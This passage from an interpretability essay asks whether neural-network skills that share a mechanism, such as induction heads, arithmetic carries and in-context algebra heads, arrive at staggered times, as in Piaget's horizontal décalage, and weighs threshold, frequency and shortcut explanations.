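The choice between the two readings depends on what counts as the same mechanism. If the same mechanism means the same heads, none of these studies shows décalage between copying and few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt's results favor succession, because some heads change from one function to the other and few-shot learning comes to depend on the newer function. Minegishi and colleagues' results favor it more strongly, because a different circuit accounts for each plateau. Feucht and colleagues' ablations suggest that two mechanisms work side by side in the trained model.

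Gao and Gao give the best case for décalage, provided that "the same mechanism" means the same procedure carried out by different heads. They describe the readers as induction heads that match classes instead of tokens. Both kinds of head attend to an earlier position that matches the current one and copy what is there. This resembles décalage in Achenbach and Weisz's narrow sense, where one concept is applied to different properties.

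As with number and weight, matching classes may be harder than matching tokens, since a network can compare two tokens directly but has to work out a sentence's class first. Gao and Gao found that models never learned to use a class that a simple linear formula could not read from their internal vectors, such as one based on the third letter of a word, however many examples the prompt contained. If this is also why retrieval comes late, the class should become readable in the 7-billion-weight model between 42 and 630 billion training tokens, shortly before retrieval begins. If the class was already readable when the model could only copy, the delay must come from the parts of the network that read it.

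## Where else do skills that share a mechanism arrive at different times, and why?

Copying and few-shot learning are a weak case of décalage because researchers have not found one component that serves both. Other groups of skills look more promising, but none of the cases here meets all three conditions: a shared component, different arrival times, and a gap that remains when the metric changes. The closest is a single attention head in a small network that does algebra with symbols whose meanings keep changing.

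### Three operations in one network

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer on three operations modulo 97: x + y, x × y and x² + y². The operations share both layers but have separate output layers. The network grokked all three, and Xu dated each by the first step at which accuracy on new pairs reached 90%. The table shows three runs from different random seeds.

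| Run | x × y | x² + y² | x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,900 | 24,800 | 30,500 |
| 2 | 15,700 | 17,500 | 19,000 |
| 3 | 12,300 | 13,000 | 13,900 |

These runs used the strongest weight decay that Xu tried, and the order is less stable with weaker weight decay. Of the 15 runs that grokked, six show this order, four have ties, and five have a different order with addition second. When the network learned only addition and multiplication, Xu reports that multiplication came first by 100 to 400 steps, except in one case where addition came first by 100 steps. But with the weakest weight decay, multiplication came 866 steps after addition on average, which that one exception cannot explain.

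The operations share layers, but this does not show that they share a mechanism. The three output layers read nearly perpendicular directions in the network's internal vectors, so the operations may use different parts of the network. Xu prevented grokking by removing a small part of each weight adjustment, but this interferes with learning in general and does not identify a component that two operations use.

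Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, looked for signs of reuse in the few directions along which the weights changed most. Nudging the weights along one of these directions disturbs the network more for some input pairs than for others. In a network trained on addition, the disturbance rose and fell with x + y, mainly at one frequency, numbered 26. That frequency accounted for 9% of the pattern in a network trained only on x² + y² and 20% in one trained on all three operations. Xu interprets the increase as reuse of addition's structure, which makes algebraic sense because x² + y² equals (x + y)² − 2xy.

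But Xu did not disable any component to see whether both operations failed. If the dates in the table are right, x² + y² also generalized 5,700 steps before addition in the first run, so the network was not applying a finished ability to add. (*Spectral Edge Dynamics* lists the same three dates in an order that would put addition first, so one of the papers has probably mislabeled them.)

Other work also leaves the question open. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), training on a mixture of similar modular operations promoted grokking, as one would expect if the operations had something in common. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) trained a non-neural statistical model on x + y and x² + y² modulo 61, and the model learned addition first. The algebra therefore does not determine the order in which they are learned.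 This case does not meet the first condition, and it reliably meets the second only when weight decay is strong.

### Language tasks with heads in common

The best evidence for a shared mechanism in language comes from a fully trained model. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, indirect object identification, the model must complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a coin to" (the answer is "Ann"). In the second, it is given a list of three objects with their colors and must name the color of one of them.

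Merullo and colleagues compared a task where the model must choose the right name with one where it must choose the right color. They replaced the output of individual attention heads with the output from a different prompt and measured the effect on the answer. Of the 32 heads that mattered most for each task, 25 were the same. Both tasks use heads that detect a repeated word and "mover" heads that copy a word from the prompt into the answer. Yet the model always preferred the right name, while it chose the right color only 49.6% of the time. It always named one of the three colors, so guessing would give 33%.

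The difference comes from a third kind of head, the inhibition head. In the name task, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the color task, the same heads are active but spread their signal over all the colors. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one related head to attend to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. They had to know the wrong colors to do this, so the experiment shows that the rest of the circuit works when it receives the right signal, but not that the model could learn to produce that signal.

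This looks like décalage, with one skill complete and the other half-formed, but without earlier checkpoints we can't compare when the two skills developed, and the second may never fully develop. Merullo and colleagues speculate that information about which object the question concerns is not ready by the layer where the inhibition heads sit. If so, the model would need more layers rather than more training.

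Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, reported when models learn two related tasks. They traced circuits at the public checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The tasks were indirect object identification and "Greater-Than", in which the model has to finish a sentence such as "The strike lasted from 1732 to 17" with a number above 32. Induction heads are part of both circuits.

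Greater-Than ability and indirect object identification both use induction heads, but indirect object identification can arrive later because it also needs name-mover heads. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and Greater-Than ability followed immediately. Name-mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on indirect object identification.

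This is only partial evidence of décalage. Tigges and colleagues confirmed that the expected kinds of head appear in both circuits, but they did not disable the same induction heads and test both tasks when the later skill arrived. Checkpoints in this period are about 2 billion tokens apart, so the whole range for name-mover heads covers only three or four checkpoints. The two tasks also use different measures. One compares probabilities, and the other compares the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

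The heads do not stay the same either. In the model with 160 million weights, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion. When heads lost such roles, others took them over, but the steps of the procedure remained stable. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sensibly warns that researchers should presume neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting, although earlier cases show that reuse can happen.

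### Questions and relative clauses

Many linguists think that questions and relative clauses depend on the same grammatical operation, which links a word or phrase at the front of a clause to a gap later on. In "who did I see?", "who" fills the gap after "see", and in "the boy that I saw", "the boy" fills the gap after "saw". A network with one mechanism for both might still learn one construction before the other.

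Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, collected detailed data on when models learn grammar but did not look for a shared mechanism. They trained 48 GPT-2 models from different random seeds and tested each one every 100 steps on 96 probes, most of which use pairs of sentences, as the BLiMP grammar benchmark does. All the models ended above chance on 64 probes. These improved in parallel but at different speeds, and 95% of them rose within the first 300 steps. The order in which the probes reached 90% of their final accuracy was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.74.

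They also compared three probes with data on 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to almost six years. The probes tested whether verbs agreed with their subjects in simple sentences, in questions and in relative clauses. The children produced these constructions in that order, and 46 of the 48 models learned the probes in the same order. If every order were equally likely, about eight would have done so.

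The models' late success on relative clauses may not reflect any grammatical skill. In "the cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose "is" by matching the verb to the nearest noun, "lady", but in "the cat of the ladies is hungry", that shortcut gives the wrong answer. On relative clauses, the models never beat chance when the shortcut fails, so they passed the probe because of the sentences where it works. On questions, they barely reached chance when the shortcut fails, although Evanson and colleagues still count questions among the constructions whose syntax the models learned.

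This case fails the test because Evanson and colleagues disabled no components, and their probes measure verb agreement rather than the link between a word and its gap. A proper test would find a component that supports that link in questions, disable it, and check whether performance on relative clauses also drops.

### The digits of a sum

Adding two five-digit numbers uses the same rule in every column, which is to add the two digits and any carry from the column to the right. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer, three-head transformer to do this and write the answer from left to right. The loss for each digit of the answer followed its own curve.

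The network calculates most digits with the same three heads. The third head collects the two digits in the current column, the second attends one column to the right, and the first attends two columns to the right. For the next digit, all three move one column to the right. On questions without carries, disabling the third head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08. The third head therefore does the basic adding, apparently for several digits.

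However, the digits that clearly came early are the ones that differ most from the rest. The first digit of the answer, which is always 0 or 1, improved much faster than the others, and the second also improved faster. Quirke and Barez found that the network uses a different procedure for these two, which they did not fully work out. The losses are also on different scales, since a network guessing evenly starts with a loss of 0.69 on a digit with two possible values and 2.30 on one with ten. The middle digits do share a procedure, but the paper gives only their separate loss curves and doesn't say when each was learned. Addition comes close to meeting the first condition, but whether it meets the second remains open.

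Disabling one component may also fail to reveal a shared mechanism. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes addition models in which several components each deliver the carry, so no single one is necessary.

Models also learn the leading digit first in other studies. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), models learned the digits of a sum from the most significant to the least, the reverse of how people usually add. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), the model wrote the answer backwards and still learned the leading digit, which is the final carry, before it solved the whole task.

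Skills arrive in a different order in multiplication. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. In all three runs, the networks learned the outermost digits of the eight-digit answer first and the two middle digits last. The carry seems to work similarly across columns. Just before writing a digit, the network represents the incoming carry as a position on a ring.

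Satariyan and colleagues tested this by replacing the network's internal vector at that point with one from a problem with a different carry. For one middle column, this changed the digit to match the new carry in up to 84% of cases. For the next column, the network assembled the carry at a neighboring position, then passed it on. The columns therefore share a type of representation, but the experiments do not show that they share a component. Satariyan and colleagues did not track the ring during training, so nobody knows whether it formed before the middle digits improved.

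### One head, three skills

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, found both the best candidate for décalage and an example of the opposite. They trained a four-layer transformer on lists of facts such as "kb = i", in which each letter stands for an element of a mathematical group. A group is a set with an operation for combining its elements, such as addition on a clock face. The meanings of the letters change from list to list, so the network has to work them out from the facts it sees. It learned several ways to do this:

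- verbatim copying, which repeats an answer given earlier in the list;
- commutative copying, which uses "kb = i" to answer "bk =";
- identity recognition, which spots a letter that leaves others unchanged, as zero does in addition;
- cancellation, which rules out answers (if "kb = i", then k combined with any other letter cannot give i).

Identity recognition and cancellation, by contrast, improved gradually and in parallel after the network had learned to copy. Todd and colleagues suggest that this is because both involve lowering the scores of letters that cannot be right. Earlier in training, two other related parts also appeared at about the same time. One raises the scores of letters in the same group, and the other raises the scores of the two letters in the question. The strict reading of Piaget would predict this for skills with a common basis. But the common basis is a hypothesis,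 because Todd and colleagues did not show that disabling one component impairs both skills. The network lowers the identity letter's score mainly through one head, while several heads contribute to cancellation.

That head, in the last layer, is also the best candidate for décalage. Todd and colleagues took its output from lists where the answer could be copied and inserted it into lists where it could not. This raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. For commutative copying, the same head raised that probability by 0.48 and was again the only one with a strong effect. During training, verbatim copying came first, then commutative copying, then full identity recognition, and this order recurred across seeds.

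So one head contributes to three skills that arrive at different times, but the evidence is incomplete. Inserting a head's output shows that the head can produce the answer, but not that the network needs it. The tests also used only the trained network. The third condition is untested, since the dates of these skills come from accuracy alone. Accuracy is especially hard to interpret for identity recognition. It stayed at about 50% for a while because the network had learned to choose one of the two letters in the question, but not which of them was correct. Disabling the head at several checkpoints and measuring the probability of the right answer for each skill would address all of these problems.

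### Why one mechanism can give staggered skills

Suppose that several tasks depend on one mechanism, and that the model can do each task once the mechanism is strong enough for it. If the mechanism's strength is the natural logarithm of the number of training steps, the model can do a task that requires a strength of 7 near step 1,100 and one that requires 9 near step 8,100. The two skills appear about 7,000 steps apart even though they share a mechanism that grows smoothly. Each additional two units of required strength multiplies the arrival time by about 7.4, so a skill that requires 11 would appear near step 59,900.

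Because of such thresholds, an ablation can also make two tasks that share a mechanism seem to have separate ones. At step 10,000, the mechanism's strength is 9.2. Removing 10% of it leaves 8.3, which is enough for the first task but not the second. Removing 30% leaves 6.4 and disrupts both. Researchers therefore need to try several strengths of ablation before deciding that two skills are independent.

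Under the threshold account, if a change in the training settings makes the strength grow 10% faster, so that it equals 1.1 times the logarithm, both tasks should arrive earlier, near steps 580 and 3,600. The later one should move by many more steps. If only one moves, a single mechanism with two thresholds cannot be the whole explanation.

A network practices a task only when its training data contain it, so frequency can affect when a skill arrives. In the algebra lists, verbatim copying can solve about 68% of cases, commutative copying another 12% and identity recognition another 4%, and the network learned them in that order. But frequency does not explain the whole order, because reasoning that chains several facts together can solve slightly more of the remaining cases than cancellation can, yet the network learned it last. In the training data that Quirke and Barez used, 61% of questions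 needed no carry, 33% needed an ordinary carry and 6% needed a carry to pass through a column that sums to 9. If each kind took the same number of examples to learn, the last would take about ten times as long as the first. Tigges and colleagues think frequency may explain why Pythia models of very different sizes learn a task at similar points in training, since they are all trained on the same text.

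Evanson and colleagues could not tell whether their models learned some constructions late because they are rare or because they are complex. Rarity and complexity are easier to separate in multiplication, because every training example contains every digit of the answer, so no digit position is rarer than another. Satariyan and colleagues also adjusted the data so that problems with many carries were common, but the middle digits were still learned last.

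In multiplication, models learn the middle digits of the answer later because those digits take extra steps to compute. In a four-digit multiplication, the units digit depends on one pair of input digits, while the thousands digit depends on four pairs and a large carry. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) found a similar delay when a model multiplied a longer number by a single digit. The model's loss on questions that use a carry stayed flat until it could work out the carries, and questions in which a carry passes through another column improved last. This is partly a measurement sequence in Brainerd's sense, because a model must find a carry before it can use it correctly.

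Better evidence comes from making a step easier. Satariyan and colleagues put a space between digits, which gives the network a separate position to prepare each one. The best run with spaces solved 89% of problems. Without spaces, the network solved 1%, and its accuracy on the middle digits never improved. However, they ran the version without spaces only once, and spaces may help in other ways, such as by lining up the columns.

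A shortcut that usually works can delay a slower mechanism because it leaves little error for that mechanism to correct. In the transformers that Edelman and colleagues studied, simple counting delayed the better strategy. Matching a verb to the nearest noun could similarly delay the learning of grammar. When two skills share a mechanism, the one with the better shortcut can pass its test first even if the network starts using the mechanism for it last. Tests that include only cases where the shortcut fails would show when the network starts using the mechanism for each skill.

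### What psychologists proposed

Psychologists offered similar explanations for children. Piaget attributed many décalages, the delays between a child's applying the same reasoning to one property and to another, to the resistance of the material, meaning that some properties are harder to organize than others. For example, a child can count chips but cannot see weight. This resembles a threshold, since the same mental operations must develop further before they work on weight.

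Juan Pascual-Leone and other neo-Piagetians argued that children can coordinate only a few pieces of information at once and that this processing capacity grows with age, so tasks with more pieces come later. In a network, the counterpart of extra pieces is extra steps. But a child's capacity grows, while the number of layers and heads in a network usually stays fixed throughout training. Limited capacity may therefore better explain why a network never learns a skill, as Merullo and colleagues suspect for the color task, than why it learns one late.

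A third explanation is familiarity, which corresponds to frequency in a neural network's training data. In a study by Michelene Chi, children skilled at chess remembered chess positions better than adults who knew less about the game. The adults remembered more digits, so a general limit on memory could not explain both results.

Differences between children help separate these explanations, and *Horizontal Decalages and Individual Differences in the Development of Concrete Operations* (de Ribaupierre, Rieben and Lautrey, 1985) considers them alongside the differences in timing between skills. Every child would acquire the skills in the same order if the material alone determined it, but the order would vary with experience if familiarity mattered. Some children grasped class inclusion before conservation of amount, some after and some at the same time, which fits the familiarity explanation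 better.

### A name for failed predictions?

Critics objected that horizontal décalage only named the theory's failures. When the abilities of a stage did not appear together, Piagetians could call the gap a décalage and keep their claim that the abilities share a structure. Explaining the gap by resistance can be circular. Children are said to conserve weight late because weight resists their reasoning, but the evidence for that resistance is that they conserve it late. The explanation in Brainerd's example of the thumb-sucking child is circular in the same way.

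Piagetians reply that a structure describes the form of a child's reasoning, not the age at which the child applies it to every kind of material. This fits Gelman and Baillargeon's defense of Piaget but does not remove the circularity. To remove it, psychologists would have to measure a material's resistance without using the ages at which children succeed, and then predict those ages.

Researchers who study networks are in a better position, because before training starts they can count how often a task occurs or how many steps it needs, and then change either one. Thresholds are the explanation most open to the old objection, because researchers could fit any gap by inferring the required strengths, 7 and 9 in the example above, from the arrival times. To test the explanation, they would need to measure the mechanism's strength directly, for instance by how much its output changes the answer,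 and then train again with settings that make it grow at a different rate. The explanation passes if the two skills still arrive at strengths of 7 and 9, but if every run needs new numbers, it explains no more than the word "décalage" did.
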